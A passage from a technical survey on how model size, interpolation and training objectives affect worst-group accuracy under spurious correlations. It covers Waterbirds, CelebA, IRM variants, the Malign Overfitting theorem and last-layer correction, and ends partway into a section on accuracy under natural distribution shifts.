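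Consider a simplified case with 10,000 training examples, 100 of them exceptions, where the spurious feature has no noise and the core feature has a noise variance of 1. With a weight of 1 on the spurious feature, the majority score exactly 1 and the exceptions score −1. Raising each exception's score by 2 adds 4/S to the squared norm, or 400/S in total. With the best possible weight on the core feature, memorization adds an average of about 0.46/S per example, or 4,600/S in total. The weight on the feature itself adds less than about 1 in either case. Both classifiers fit the training data perfectly, but training favours the one with the smaller norm, which relies on the spurious feature and will fail on new exceptions.

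Nagarajan and colleagues use a similar comparison of norms to explain why maximum-margin classifiers keep some weight on a spurious feature. Sagawa and colleagues also compare large models with smaller ones. Their theorem assumes at least 2,000 majority examples for every exception, at least 100 exceptions, a nearly noiseless spurious feature, a core feature with a noise variance of at least 1, and a value of S small enough that memorizing requires a large norm. With enough noise inputs, the maximum-margin classifier then has, with high probability, a worst-group error of at least 2/3. In a case of the same kind but with no noise inputs and unlimited data, a reweighted classifier has a worst-group error below 1/4. Using the core feature alone in that case would give an error of about 16% in every group.

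These conditions are far more extreme than those in the image data. They imply at least 200,000 majority examples, with 2,000 for each exception, whereas Waterbirds has about 19 for each exception. The theorem therefore shows that the mechanism is possible but doesn't predict the measured errors. It also concerns a model enlarged by adding noise inputs, which is different from widening a network. Sagawa and colleagues examined part of this difference in simulations, where random-features models past the threshold behaved much like the linear model with noise inputs. Very small ones did poorly, because a few random features can't express the core feature well.

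### Two conditions on the data

The memorization argument implies that increasing model size should hurt only when exceptions are rare and the spurious feature is more informative than the core feature. Sagawa and colleagues varied both conditions in simulations with 3,000 examples, each with 100 core and 100 spurious inputs. At first, 90% of examples belonged to the majority, and the core inputs had a noise variance of 100, compared with 1 for the spurious inputs. The results resembled those on the photographs. A model below the interpolation threshold had the lowest worst-group error, 28.5%, while the error of very large models levelled off at around 55%.

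Removing either condition reversed the effect. Interpolating models had a lower worst-group error than all the smaller models when the exceptions made up half the data, and also when the researchers replaced the spurious signal with noise. When they made the spurious inputs gradually noisier, small models kept their advantage only while those inputs were at least about as informative as the core inputs. Average error fell with model size in every setting.

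The simplified case follows the same pattern. If 5,000 of the 10,000 examples are exceptions, the spurious feature is useless, and memorizing every example without it takes 10,000/S, more than twice the 4,600/S needed with the core feature. If the core feature has almost no noise, it leaves almost nothing to memorize.

A larger majority raised worst-group error in small models too. But making the spurious inputs more informative had little effect on them, because reweighting had already steered them toward the core inputs.

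### Balancing groups by discarding data

If the rarity of exceptions causes the problem, removing majority examples should help. Sagawa and colleagues randomly removed images from the larger groups until every group was the size of the smallest, then trained as usual. This left four groups of 1,387 images each in CelebA, together 3.4% of the data, and four groups of 56 each in Waterbirds.

When networks were trained on the balanced subset, increasing model size lowered both average and worst-group error. On CelebA, an interpolating network trained this way had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best small network trained with reweighting on all the data. Their average errors were almost the same, at 11.1% and 11.3%.

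Discarding data and reweighting both balance the groups' influence on the loss, but they have opposite effects in large models because an interpolating classifier has to fit every training example, whatever its weight. Reweighting keeps all the majority examples, and a classifier that uses the core feature has to memorize many of them. Discarding most of the majority examples removes the need to memorize them.

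The balanced network's average error was still more than twice the 4.6% that ordinary training reached on the full dataset. Sagawa and colleagues describe a tension between using large models and using all the data, since both reduce average error.

Raising the weight decay penalty from 0.0001 to 0.1 stopped large reweighted models from interpolating and considerably lowered their worst-group error, though their average error rose. On Waterbirds, larger models then appeared to do better. On CelebA, the best network was still one of the smaller ones, so preventing interpolation reduced the harm from increasing model size but did not always reverse the trend. Strong weight decay did not solve the problem for models trained without reweighting.

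### Larger models under ordinary training

Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, reached an apparently opposite conclusion, that larger models do not worsen performance on rare groups and sometimes improve it. They used only ERM, arguing that developers often lack group labels. They varied the depth and width of several families of image networks and of BERT, a language model, and compared pretrained networks with ones trained from random weights.

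Besides Waterbirds and CelebA, they used MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. The task is to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "no" and "never" appear mostly in contradictions, which makes negation a spurious feature. The rarest group has 1,483 of the 205,357 training examples. In these pairs, the first sentence implies the second, and the second contains a negation.

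Larger pretrained models had lower worst-group error on Waterbirds and MultiNLI. On Waterbirds, ResNet152's worst-group error was about 18% lower than ResNet18's. Size made no significant difference on CelebA, or on any of the datasets when networks were trained from scratch.

Differences in the training objectives and in the smallest models' errors explain most of the disagreement. With reweighting, the small models in Sagawa's experiments had worst-group errors of about 26%, which left room for larger models to do worse. With ordinary training (ERM), small models already had errors near 50%, because classifying by background works for 95% of the birds and the loss does not discourage it. Sagawa and colleagues also reported that worst-group error under ERM was high at every size. When Pham and colleagues repeated those experiments with ERM, worst-group error fell slightly as the models grew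 and then settled near 50%. Increasing model size does no harm in this setting, but partly because the small models' worst-group error was already high.

Pham and colleagues' models still had high error on rare groups. In one comparison, worst-group error under ERM was 60.5% on Waterbirds, 41.6% on CelebA and 32.5% on MultiNLI. Earlier results for GroupDRO, which requires group labels, were 15.4%, 11.7% and 22.3%. They recommend larger pretrained models only when group labels are unavailable.

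The improvement in pretrained models adds to Sagawa's findings, and may arise because the two studies increased model size differently. Sagawa's Waterbirds classifiers all used the output of the same ResNet18, so extra random features added no new information about the bird. A pretrained ResNet152 has learned different and usually better features from ImageNet. If these make the bird easier to recognize, they weaken one of the two conditions under which size does harm. Pham and colleagues did not test this explanation and left the role of pretraining to later work.

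### Class balance in pretrained models

LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) found in *The Group Robustness is in the Details* that the effect of size in pretrained models depends on how developers balance the classes. Class balancing requires only the labels, such as "blond", not the groups. The researchers trained six sizes of ConvNeXt-V2, an image network, and five sizes of BERT, with models ranging from 3.4 to 101 million parameters. They continued training well past the usual stopping point so that any overfitting would show.

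With a suitable balancing method, larger models generally did better on the worst group. On Waterbirds and CelebA, the improvement continued well beyond the interpolation threshold. On CivilComments, a set of online comments in which mentions of certain identities correlate with toxicity, worst-group accuracy fell slightly past the threshold. BERT never interpolated MultiNLI, and its accuracy there rose steeply with size. Without balancing, or with the wrong method, increasing size had no effect or lowered worst-group accuracy. When LaBonte and colleagues repeated some of Pham's experiments with balanced classes, size helped much more on Waterbirds. On CelebA, balancing improved networks of every size but did not change the trend with size.

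The suitable method depends on which class contains the exceptions. Cutting the larger class to the size of the smaller one worked well on CelebA because the exceptions, blond men, are in the smaller class. The method keeps all 1,387 of them and roughly triples their share of the data. It did harm on Waterbirds because some of the exceptions are in the larger class, so it keeps only about 56 of the 184 landbirds on water.

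Showing the smaller class more often, or giving it more weight, failed differently. On CelebA and CivilComments, worst-group accuracy collapsed as training continued, until it was no better than without balancing. LaBonte and colleagues believe the networks overfitted the few exceptions that were shown so often. This agrees with Sagawa's account of what happens to upweighted examples once a model can fit them all.

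Careful tuning, including early stopping or regularization, can prevent the collapse, so reweighting can still work. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) lists worst-group errors for reweighting by group of 12.4% on Waterbirds, 15.7% on CelebA and 30.4% on MultiNLI, when researchers had group labels for both training and tuning. These errors are far below those of Sagawa's interpolating models.

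But such tuning requires enough exceptions in the validation data. Waterbirds has 133 waterbirds on land in its validation data, more than twice as many as in its training data. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared correction methods with very few exceptions in either set, as might happen with medical images. They found that the shortage made validation results unreliable for choosing models and settings.

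### A size comparison without training on CelebA

Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 models that had learned from images paired with text, without training them on CelebA. Each model classified faces by comparing them with descriptions such as "a photo of a person with blonde hair". The models could not have memorized CelebA's blond men in the way Sagawa describes, so the test shows whether size affects error on rare groups independently of interpolation.

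Across all the models, worst-group accuracy on CelebA rose with parameter count, with a rank correlation of 0.48. But the models also differed in many other ways, including their training data. Sarridis and colleagues therefore identified 11 series in which only the size of the image network changed. Within these, a larger network raised accuracy on ImageNet in 25 of 26 comparisons, by an average of 2.6 points. On CelebA's worst group, it lowered accuracy in 16 of the 26, with an average change of −0.6 points. The comparisons overlap because each series contributes every pair of its sizes. They show no consistent benefit from a larger network, and the average loss is too small to be evidence of harm.

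Results for the same networks varied far more on UrbanCars, where the background and a nearby object both correlate with the type of car. Larger networks did worse on the worst group by 4.2 points on average, but the larger network did better in 12 comparisons and the smaller in 13. Across all 194 models, size correlated at 0.52 with accuracy on pictures where both spurious features matched the label, but at only 0.16 where both conflicted with it. The amount of training data correlated almost equally with the two accuracies, at 0.53 and 0.54. The larger models seem to have been better mainly at using context, which doesn't help when the context is misleading.

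### Changing the loss

Reweighting loses its effect gradually as a model gains parameters, even before it can separate the classes. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, studied the common practice of freezing a trained network and refitting only its final layer, which often has fewer weights than there are examples. They derived the best weight for a rare class in a model with two classes, normally distributed features and a squared loss. If q is the share of the rare class and δ the number of parameters per example, the two classes have equal errors when the rare class has a weight of

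(1 − q)/q + [(1 − q)/q − 1] × δ/(2q − δ).

For a rare class with 20% of the data, the weight is 4 when data are unlimited, the usual ratio of class sizes. It rises to 7 at δ = 0.2 and grows without limit as δ approaches 0.4. Beyond that point, no weight can balance the errors. When Stromberg and colleagues refitted the final layers of real image networks, those with more parameters per example also needed larger weights.

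In this setting, reweighting does better than discarding data. At δ = 0.2, with the class centres four standard deviations apart, their formulas give an error of 5.5% in both classes with the best weight and 9.1% after cutting the larger class to the size of the smaller. Sagawa's preference for discarding data therefore applies to models that interpolate. When a model can't separate the classes, reweighting still changes the fit, and the model benefits from the extra examples.

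For models that do interpolate, Kini, Oymak and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization*, proposed changing the loss in a way that continues to matter. For an example in group g with score m in the correct direction, their loss is

ω_g × log(1 + e^(ι_g − Δ_g m)).

The weight ω_g and the added term ι_g shift the score by a fixed amount, so they lose their influence as scores grow, as the weight of 62 did. The factor Δ_g keeps its influence because it multiplies the score. Kini and colleagues proved that, for separable data and linear models, training leads to a maximum-margin classifier whose required margin can differ between groups. A smaller Δ_g requires a larger margin.

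On Waterbirds, they set Δ_g to the ratio of the group's size to the largest group's size, raised to the power 0.3. In a linear model, this would require a waterbird on land to have a margin about 3.5 times that of a landbird on land. In the simplified case described earlier, memorizing an exception while relying on the spurious feature would then add about 20/S to the squared norm of the weights, instead of 4/S. If the required margin were large enough, relying on the spurious feature would take a larger norm than relying on the core feature.

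They trained a pretrained ResNet50 for 300 epochs and measured its worst-group error at the end, without early stopping.

| Training loss | Worst-group error on Waterbirds |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 31.9% |
| Added term | 29.9% |
| Multiplying factor | 24.6% |
| Added term and multiplying factor | 23.3% |
| GroupDRO | 24.8% |
| GroupDRO and multiplying factor | 20.1% |

The differences among the middle rows are small, given that results varied by about two points between runs. The multiplying factor clearly did better than the added term alone. Early in training, though, the multiplying factor weakens the influence of the rare groups, and the added term can restore it.

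Kini and colleagues did not vary the size of the ResNet50, but in a simulation with 100 examples and up to 300 inputs, they found double descent in the error averaged over a common and a rare class. Past the threshold, the multiplying factor gave lower error than the added term.

Behnia, Wang and Thrampoulidis (2022), in *On how to avoid exacerbating spurious correlations when models are overparameterized*, proved that an interpolating linear classifier trained with a version of this loss can have a low worst-group error, however rare the exceptions are. With well-chosen factors, the error is at most

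Q(c × R/√d),

where d is the number of inputs, R is the combined squared strength of the core and spurious signals, c is a constant and Q(t) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds t. If R grows faster than √d, the error approaches zero as d increases. With only weights and added terms, it can stay above a fixed level when exceptions are rare and the spurious signal is strong.

The proof requires the number of inputs to exceed roughly the square of the number of examples. The error falls only because the total signal grows with the number of inputs, so the theorem does not describe a network that gets wider while its data stay the same. Behnia and colleagues also assume that the core signal is at least as strong as the spurious one. In Sagawa's simulations, increasing model size did harm only when the spurious feature was at least about as informative as the core feature, so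 the theorem covers roughly the cases in which size did no harm.

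## A proof that interpolation can rule out invariance

Kini and Behnia's modified losses are meant to steer a large model toward a better classifier among those that fit every training example. Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022) proved in *Malign Overfitting* that this cannot always work. In some high-dimensional problems, every learning rule that fits the training data with a positive margin relies on the spurious feature, although a rule that leaves some examples unfitted can avoid doing so. Sagawa and colleagues' earlier proof of high worst-group error covered only the maximum-margin classifier.

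### Two domains and one spurious direction

In the model that Wald and colleagues analyse, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and an example is

x = y μ_c + θ y μ_s + noise.

Here μ_c and μ_s are orthogonal vectors in d dimensions, and the noise has variance σ² in every direction. The core feature μ_c has the same relation to the label in every domain, while the relation of the spurious feature μ_s to the label depends on the domain's value of θ, which lies between −1 and 1. At θ = 1 the spurious feature agrees with the label, at θ = 0 it carries no information about the label, and at θ = −1 it is reversed. The learner has N = N₁ + N₂ examples, N₁ from a domain with θ = 1 and N₂ from a domain with another value, θ₂, and knows which domain each example came from.

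A linear classifier w predicts the sign of w·x. Its error in a domain is

Q( (w·μ_c + θ w·μ_s) / (σ‖w‖) ),

where Q(t) is again the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds t. The *robust error* is the highest value of this error over all θ from −1 to 1. If w·μ_s is at least as large as w·μ_c, the numerator reaches zero or less at some θ in that range, and the robust error is at least 1/2.

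Several definitions of invariance are equivalent in this model. Invariance can mean that the two domains have the same distribution of scores given the label, the same loss, or equally reliable predicted probabilities, and each of these requires w·μ_s = 0.

The theorem also needs a definition of interpolation. Zero training error is too loose, because anyone could take an invariant classifier and add a special case for each training example it gets wrong. Wald and colleagues therefore require a *normalized margin* of γ, meaning that every training example satisfies

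y(w·x)/‖w‖ > γ√(σ²d).

The square root is roughly the length of an example, so γ measures how far the examples lie from the decision boundary relative to their length.

### What the theorem states

Choose any N₁ and N₂ above 65, any margin γ up to 1/(4√N) and any target error ε. If θ₂ is not too negative, there are signal strengths, a noise level and a dimension d for which the following statements each hold with a probability of at least 99%:

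- A two-stage method learns a classifier with a robust error below ε.
- The average of the vectors yx over the training set is a classifier that separates the data with a margin above 1/(4√N).
- Any classifier learned from the data that separates it with margin γ has a robust error of at least 1/2.

The proof fixes the margin γ before choosing the problem. In any one problem, a classifier with a margin far below γ might still be invariant. But every positive margin rules out invariance in some problem, so no rule that always achieves a fixed positive margin can guarantee invariance in general.

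### Why fitting the data brings in the spurious feature

The proof first shows that only combinations of the training examples matter. Any w is the sum of such a combination and a remainder at right angles to all the examples. The directions of μ_c and μ_s are random and unknown to the learner, so their parts outside the span of the examples could point anywhere in the remaining d − N dimensions. When d − N is large, a random direction is almost at right angles to any direction the learner picks, with a typical overlap of 1/√(d − N). With 900 examples and a million input dimensions, that overlap is about 0.001. The remainder therefore has almost no effect on w·μ_c or w·μ_s.

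The second step uses the margin. Write w as Σ βᵢyᵢxᵢ, and choose units in which each example has a length of about 1 and so does w. The noise in different examples is nearly at right angles, so example i has a score of roughly βᵢ in the direction of its correct label. Every βᵢ must then be at least about γ. If A is the sum of the βᵢ in the first domain and B the sum in the second, then, leaving out small terms,

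w·μ_c ≈ (A + B) r_c² and w·μ_s ≈ (A + θ₂B) r_s²,

where r_c and r_s are the lengths of μ_c and μ_s.

Suppose θ₂ = 0, so the spurious feature is uninformative in the second domain. An invariant classifier would then need A = 0, which means it would have to learn from the second domain alone. But fitting the first domain's examples makes A at least N₁γ, and each of those examples contains a small component of μ_s.

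A larger B makes the spurious part smaller relative to the core part, but B cannot exceed about √N₂ because w has a fixed length. With 800 examples in the first domain, 100 in the second and a margin of 1/120, A is at least 6.7 and B at most 10, so A is at least 40% of the total. The spurious part of the score then outweighs the core part whenever r_s² is at least 2.5 times r_c². The signal strengths in the theorem depend on the margin because, with a margin ten times smaller, A could be as little as 6% of the total, and r_s² would then have to be 16 times r_c².

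### Invariant classifiers that the data do not reveal

Invariant interpolating classifiers exist in these problems. One is w = μ_c, which classifies every training example correctly with high probability when ε is small enough. Another is the average of yx with each example's spurious part subtracted, and its margin is about as large as the ordinary average's. The learner would have to know μ_c or μ_s to compute either. When Wald and colleagues removed the spurious part from simulated data before training, the model fitted every example and had high robust accuracy.

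The model has enough capacity, so the obstacle is a lack of information. The theorem does not cover a learner with prior knowledge of the core feature, because the proof relies on the directions being random. Pretraining on other data can supply this knowledge, as can data augmentation based on a known invariance, which Wald and colleagues do not analyze.

Their two-stage method works without such knowledge. It splits each domain's examples in half. The first stage averages yx over one half of each domain, which gives w₁ ≈ μ_c + μ_s and w₂ ≈ μ_c + θ₂μ_s, plus noise. The second stage uses the other halves to choose only two numbers, v₁ and v₂, for the combined classifier v₁w₁ + v₂w₂. Examples with label +1 must receive the same average score in both domains. With plenty of data, this means v₁ + θ₂v₂ = 0. If θ₂ = 1/2, the method can take v₁ = −1/2 and v₂ = 1, so the spurious parts cancel, leaving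 μ_c/2.

The same constraint has little effect on a model with more inputs than examples, because such a model can give every training example a score of exactly y. Its scores and losses then match across the training domains, so a penalty that compares them is zero, even if they would differ greatly on new examples. Adjusting two numbers cannot produce such an exact fit to hundreds of held-out examples.

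### Simulations and bird photographs

Wald and colleagues simulated this model with 800 examples at θ = 1 and 100 at θ = 0, and made the spurious signal twice as long as the core signal. They increased the number of inputs from about ten to more than a thousand and repeated each run with 15 random seeds. Besides ERM and their own method, they tested five methods designed for robustness across domains. Galstyan and colleagues had used two of these, invariant risk minimization (IRM) and GroupDRO, on the lymph-node patches. The other three were VREx, which penalizes differences between the domains' losses, and CORAL and MMD, which match the distribution of features across domains.

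With few inputs, these methods had much higher robust accuracy than ERM. As the number of inputs grew, all five came to fit the training data perfectly and lost their advantage. IRM became almost identical to ERM. The two-stage method did not interpolate and remained robust.

The researchers then trained the same kind of random-features classifier as Sagawa and colleagues on Waterbirds. They compared the share of waterbirds that the classifier missed on each background, and added a penalty to the training loss for the gap between these shares. With fewer than about 1,000 random features, the penalty reduced the gap on test images. With more features, the classifier fitted every training image and the penalty had no effect.

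For the two-stage version, they trained one classifier on the images with land backgrounds and another on those with water backgrounds, then learned how to combine the two outputs. The penalty now reduced the gap by about 20% on average, regardless of the number of features. A penalty can therefore keep working in a large model, although most of the gap remained here.

### How far the theorem reaches

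The proof requires θ₂ to be above −N₁γ/√(288N₂), which excludes some cases in which interpolation does no harm. If the two domains are the same size and the margin is the largest the theorem allows, this bound is about −0.01, so the proof does not apply if the second domain reverses the spurious feature even slightly. With equal-sized domains at θ = 1 and θ = −1, the spurious parts of the two domains cancel in the average of yx. Used as a classifier, this average is invariant and can still interpolate. This is consistent with Sagawa's finding that large networks did well on rare groups when trained on a balanced subset.

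The theorem covers every possible θ₂ only when one domain is far smaller than the other. At the largest margin, the ratio must be about 4,600 to 1, so the larger domain needs at least 300,000 examples.

The proof's constants are also extreme. For the simulation's sample sizes, it would require trillions of inputs and an r_s² about 80 times r_c². The robustness methods failed in the simulation with about a thousand inputs and an r_s² only 4 times r_c², so the constants are probably far from the true limits. But unlike the proof, which covers every rule, the simulation tested only particular methods.

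The theorem concerns a linear model that grows by adding inputs, so it does not show that a wider network must be less invariant. The Waterbirds experiment is closer to widening a network because it varied the number of random features. Wald and colleagues expect their result to extend to nonlinear classifiers but have not proved it. They argue that a method that fails in such a simple setting is unlikely to succeed in a harder one. Their argument is a reason to doubt general guarantees, but networks may still do well on particular datasets. The conference version of *Malign Overfitting* had the subtitle "Interpolation and Invariance are Fundamentally at Odds". The later subtitle, "Interpolation Can Provably Preclude Invariance", describes the theorem more accurately.

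### Low average error without invariance

Double descent does not remove this failure, as the classifier that averages yx shows. With the simulation's sample sizes and signal strengths, its average score in the correct direction is proportional to 1 + 3.56θ. That expression equals 4.56 in the first training domain (θ = 1), 1 in the second (θ = 0) and −2.56 in a domain that reverses the spurious feature (θ = −1). Under the theorem's scaling, an example's total noise stays constant as inputs are added, so the noise in any one direction shrinks. The classifier's error then approaches zero in both training domains and 100% in the reversed one.

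Average error can therefore keep falling past the interpolation threshold, as in the second descent, while robust error remains high. In the theorem's settings, this failure affects every classifier with the required margin, however far past the threshold the classifier is, whereas the double-descent peak occurs near the threshold.

Early stopping and strong weight decay can remove the double descent peak. They also prevent interpolation, so the theorem no longer applies, but this doesn't make the model invariant. In the simulation, ERM was less robust than the invariance methods even when there were too few input features to interpolate the training data.

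### Why the IRM penalty vanishes

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) is the best-known method for learning invariant features, but it fails in large networks. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) describes IRM as a search for features on which the same final layer is optimal in every training domain. A spurious feature should fail this test because the best weight for it differs between domains.

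Solving this problem exactly is difficult, since checking each set of features means finding the best final layer for every domain. The usual approximation, IRMv1, minimizes

Σ_e [ R_e(f) + λ (dR_e(s·f)/ds at s = 1)² ],

where R_e(f) is the average loss of the model f in domain e, λ is the weight of the penalty, and s multiplies all the model's outputs. If larger or smaller outputs would reduce the loss in some domain, the final layer is not optimal there and the penalty is positive.

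Fitting the data closely also makes this penalty small. With the logistic loss, the derivative is −0.27 for an example with a score of 1 in the correct direction, −0.033 at a score of 5, and −0.0005 at 10. Once a network gives every training example a high score, the penalty almost disappears, whichever features produced the scores.

*Bayesian Invariant Risk Minimization* (Lin, Dong and colleagues, 2022) proved the general case. Since the loss cannot be negative, a final layer that reaches zero loss in every domain is optimal in every domain. Any model that fits the training data perfectly is therefore a solution of IRM, even if it uses only spurious features. VREx has the same weakness because the domains' losses are equal when they are all zero.

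When the training loss is close to zero, the derivatives are too. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (Yoshida and Slavakis, 2025) proved that if the total training loss is at most δ, the squared derivative in each domain is at most 2Lδ, where L limits how quickly the derivative can change. Wald and colleagues also proved that, on separable data, a linear model trained with IRMv1 approaches the maximum-margin classifier as the weight penalty shrinks to zero, just as it does with ordinary training.

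### Coloured digits with noisy labels

Most tests of IRM use another version of coloured digits, with two classes and two colours. The colour agrees with the label in 90% of images in one training domain and 80% in the other, but in only 10% of test images. A quarter of the labels are wrong, so a classifier that uses shape alone can be right about 75% of the time in every domain. One that uses only colour is right 85% of the time in training and 10% in testing.

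Lin and colleagues first trained networks on these images with ERM and measured the VREx penalty without applying it. The penalty rose as the networks learned to use colour, then fell toward zero as they memorized the training images. At that point, changing the colour still changed the prediction for 60–70% of test images. The penalty vanished sooner in wider networks and with fewer training images.

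Applying the penalties during training helped, but less so in larger networks. With 10,000 training images, VREx's test accuracy fell from 55.2% to 32.4% as the width of the hidden layers rose from 64 to 1,024. In *Sparse Invariant Risk Minimization*, Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2022) ran a similar sweep with 50,000 images. The table gives test accuracy at four of their six widths. The last column is for networks trained on images without the spurious colour.

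| Width of hidden layers | ERM | IRMv1 | Sparse IRM | No spurious colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 14.9% | 59.8% | 63.5% | 72.6% |
| 160 | 20.2% | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.9% |
| 390 | 22.4% | 63.2% | 72.5% | 73.0% |
| 640 | 22.6% | 60.2% | 73.6% | 74.5% |

Whether larger networks do better out of distribution depends on the training objective. Under ERM, wider networks did slightly better on the shifted test images, though still far worse than guessing. Under IRMv1, accuracy rose up to a width of 160 and then fell. Even the widest IRMv1 network was much more accurate than any ERM network, so the penalty had lost only part of its effect.

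### Averaging over final layers

Lin and colleagues propose a Bayesian version of IRM that replaces the single final layer with a probability distribution over final layers. For a given set of features, they estimate one distribution from all the training data and another from each domain. The penalty is how much better a domain's own distribution fits its data than the shared one does. With invariant features and plenty of data, the distributions agree and the penalty is close to zero. A single final layer can fit a small sample by chance, and averaging over many final layers reduces this risk, much as Cheng and Spiegel's Bayesian ensemble reduced the double-descent peak.

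In the 10,000-image experiment, the Bayesian version's accuracy fell only from 67.4% to 63.5% as the networks grew. Using networks of one width, Lin and colleagues also tested whether ordinary regularization would work as well.

| Method | Weight decay | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRMv1 | none | 95.2% | 21.8% |
| IRMv1 | 0.001 | 86.4% | 35.6% |
| IRMv1 | 0.01 | 65.3% | 49.8% |
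| IRMv1 | 0.1 | 50.5% | 50.4% |
| IRMv1 with early stopping | 0.01 | 63.6% | 50.7% |
| Bayesian IRM | 0.001 | 66.7% | 66.4% |

Without weight decay, the network matched 95% of the training labels. Colour alone would match 85%, so the network must have memorized many of the wrong labels. Weight decay of 0.01 prevented this but was not enough to make the network use shape. Its test accuracy remained about 16 points below that of the Bayesian version, which had similar training accuracy.

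### Limiting the number of connections

Zhou and colleagues instead limit how many of a network's connections can be active at any time during training. They explain why using a linear model that chooses among core features, spurious features and random noise. If the model has more features than training examples, using all of them gives zero loss, so IRM does not favor the core features. If the spurious and random features alone outnumber the examples, the model can reach zero loss without any core feature. Limiting the number of features it can use prevents this. Zhou and colleagues prove that the set of core features has the lowest loss when the limit equals the number of core features and there are enough examples. The number of examples required grows only with the logarithm of the number of features.

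Developers do not know the number of core features, but Zhou and colleagues report that the limit's exact value made little difference in their experiments. With the limit, accuracy on the coloured digits rose with width and came within a percentage point of the accuracy achieved by training without the spurious colour. At a width of 640, a small classifier could recover an image's colour from the IRMv1 network's features 89% of the time, compared with 50% for the sparse network, which is no better than guessing.

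The timing of the limit affects accuracy. On photographs of objects against coloured backgrounds, a ResNet-18 reached 72.5% with IRMv1 and 87.4% with the sparse version. When the researchers trained the full network first and removed connections afterwards, it reached only 58.4%. They suggest that full training had already favoured spurious features, so pruning discarded core ones.

Network size may still matter given these results, because the limit reduces how much of a wide network is used, and a wider network offers more connections to choose from. Du and Banerjee continue this line of work in *Computationally Efficient Methods for Invariant Feature Selection with Sparsity*, noting that most versions of IRM have no explicit way to select features.

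### Failures that do not depend on size

IRM can fail even with unlimited data. Rosenfeld and colleagues analysed a linear problem in which the relation between several features and the label varies between domains. IRM finds the best invariant predictor if there are more training domains than such features, and otherwise relies on some of those features. With fewer domains, a predictor that uses only these unreliable features can have a lower training loss than the invariant one. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) showed that IRMv1 can also miss invariant features in very simple problems and do worse than ERM.

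Wald's model has two domains and one spurious direction, so it meets Rosenfeld's condition. Its failure comes from interpolating a finite sample, and adding domains would not necessarily solve it.

Training details account for some of the differences between IRM methods. In *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?*, Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2023) observed that most experiments on coloured digits computed each update from all 50,000 images. With batches of 1,000, all seven methods they tested improved, and the gap between the best and worst shrank from 2.5 to 1.1 percentage points. IRMv1 reached 68.3%, the Bayesian version 68.7% and the sparse version 68.8%. This comparison does not vary network size, so it does not show whether small batches would also prevent the decline in wider networks.

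### Extrapolating the penalty

Yoshida and Slavakis change the IRMv1 penalty, which averages the derivatives over a domain before squaring them, so positive and negative values can cancel. They square each example's derivative before averaging. They also make the penalty depend on how much this average differs between domains. One version adds the variance across domains. The other gives extra weight to the domain with the largest penalty and can give the others negative weight, which imitates a domain more extreme than any in the training data.

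With a ResNet-18, adding the variance raised IRMv1's accuracy on the coloured digits from 64.7% to 68.1%. It made little difference on coloured pictures of clothing (74.3% to 74.8%), on PACS (75.5% to 75.9%) or on VLCS, which combines four photograph collections (58.4% both times). ERM reached only 30.9% on the digits and 28.4% on the clothing, but its 76.7% on PACS was higher than any IRM method's accuracy in the comparison. IRM's benefit over ERM appears where a known spurious correlation reverses, but is much less clear where the style of the images changes.

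The new penalty does not fully solve the original problem, because each example's derivative still approaches zero as its score grows. A network that fits every training example with high scores will therefore also have a small penalty. In the digit experiment, the new penalty fell less sharply than the IRMv1 penalty, which may be why it remained useful for longer.

### Correcting the last layer afterwards

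A developer can also let a large network fit the training data and correct it later. In *Overparameterisation and Worst-Case Generalisation*, Menon, Rawat and Kumar (2021) trained networks with ERM and found that images from different groups still formed reasonably distinct clusters in the learned features. This suggested that the error on rare groups came mainly from the final layer.

They tested two corrections. The first freezes the features and retrains the final layer, for example on a subset with fewer images from the common groups. The second leaves the network unchanged and adjusts its classification threshold separately for each value of the spurious attribute. Both were competitive with methods that change training from the start. After correction, larger networks could have lower worst-group error as well as lower average error.

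This result does not contradict Wald's theorem, because the corrected classifier need not fit every training example. Wald and colleagues list Menon's approach among the methods similar to their own two-stage procedure, along with last-layer retraining, which Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson studied in 2022. All of these methods learn features with a large model and then adjust far fewer parameters to impose the desired behaviour.

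Correcting a model by retraining on a balanced subset requires group labels for some images, and correcting it with separate thresholds requires knowing the spurious attribute of each new image. The attribute can be known when it is the background of a photograph, but a threshold chosen for one hospital may not suit an unfamiliar one.

The last layer also grows with the width of the network. A ResNet-18 passes 512 numbers to its last layer, while a balanced subset of Waterbirds contains 224 images, so the retrained layer may interpolate too. This can be harmless when the data are balanced, as in Sagawa's experiments, but with unbalanced data, interpolation in the last layer could again rule out invariance.

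Correcting the last layer cannot restore a core feature that the network never learned. In Wald's model, both first-stage classifiers contain μ_c, so the second stage can recover it. Whether a trained network has learned the core feature depends on the data and on any earlier training.

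## Image classifiers on naturally occurring shifts

Researchers built the coloured digits and Waterbirds datasets so that one known correlation would fail at test time. Naturally occurring shifts, such as a new hospital or a later batch of satellite images, change many things at once. The best-known finding on these shifts is that a model's accuracy on shifted data usually rises with its accuracy on data like its training set, which favours larger models.

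### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models for *Accuracy on the Line*, from nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests to large convolutional networks. They plotted each model's accuracy on shifted data against its in-distribution accuracy. Both axes used a probit scale, which replaces an accuracy p with the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p, so 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 1.28 and 99% becomes 2.33. On this scale, the models often lay close to a straight line. The table gives R², the share of the variation that the line accounts for.

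| Training data | Shifted test data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a re-collected test set | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, a re-collected test set | 219 | 0.996 |
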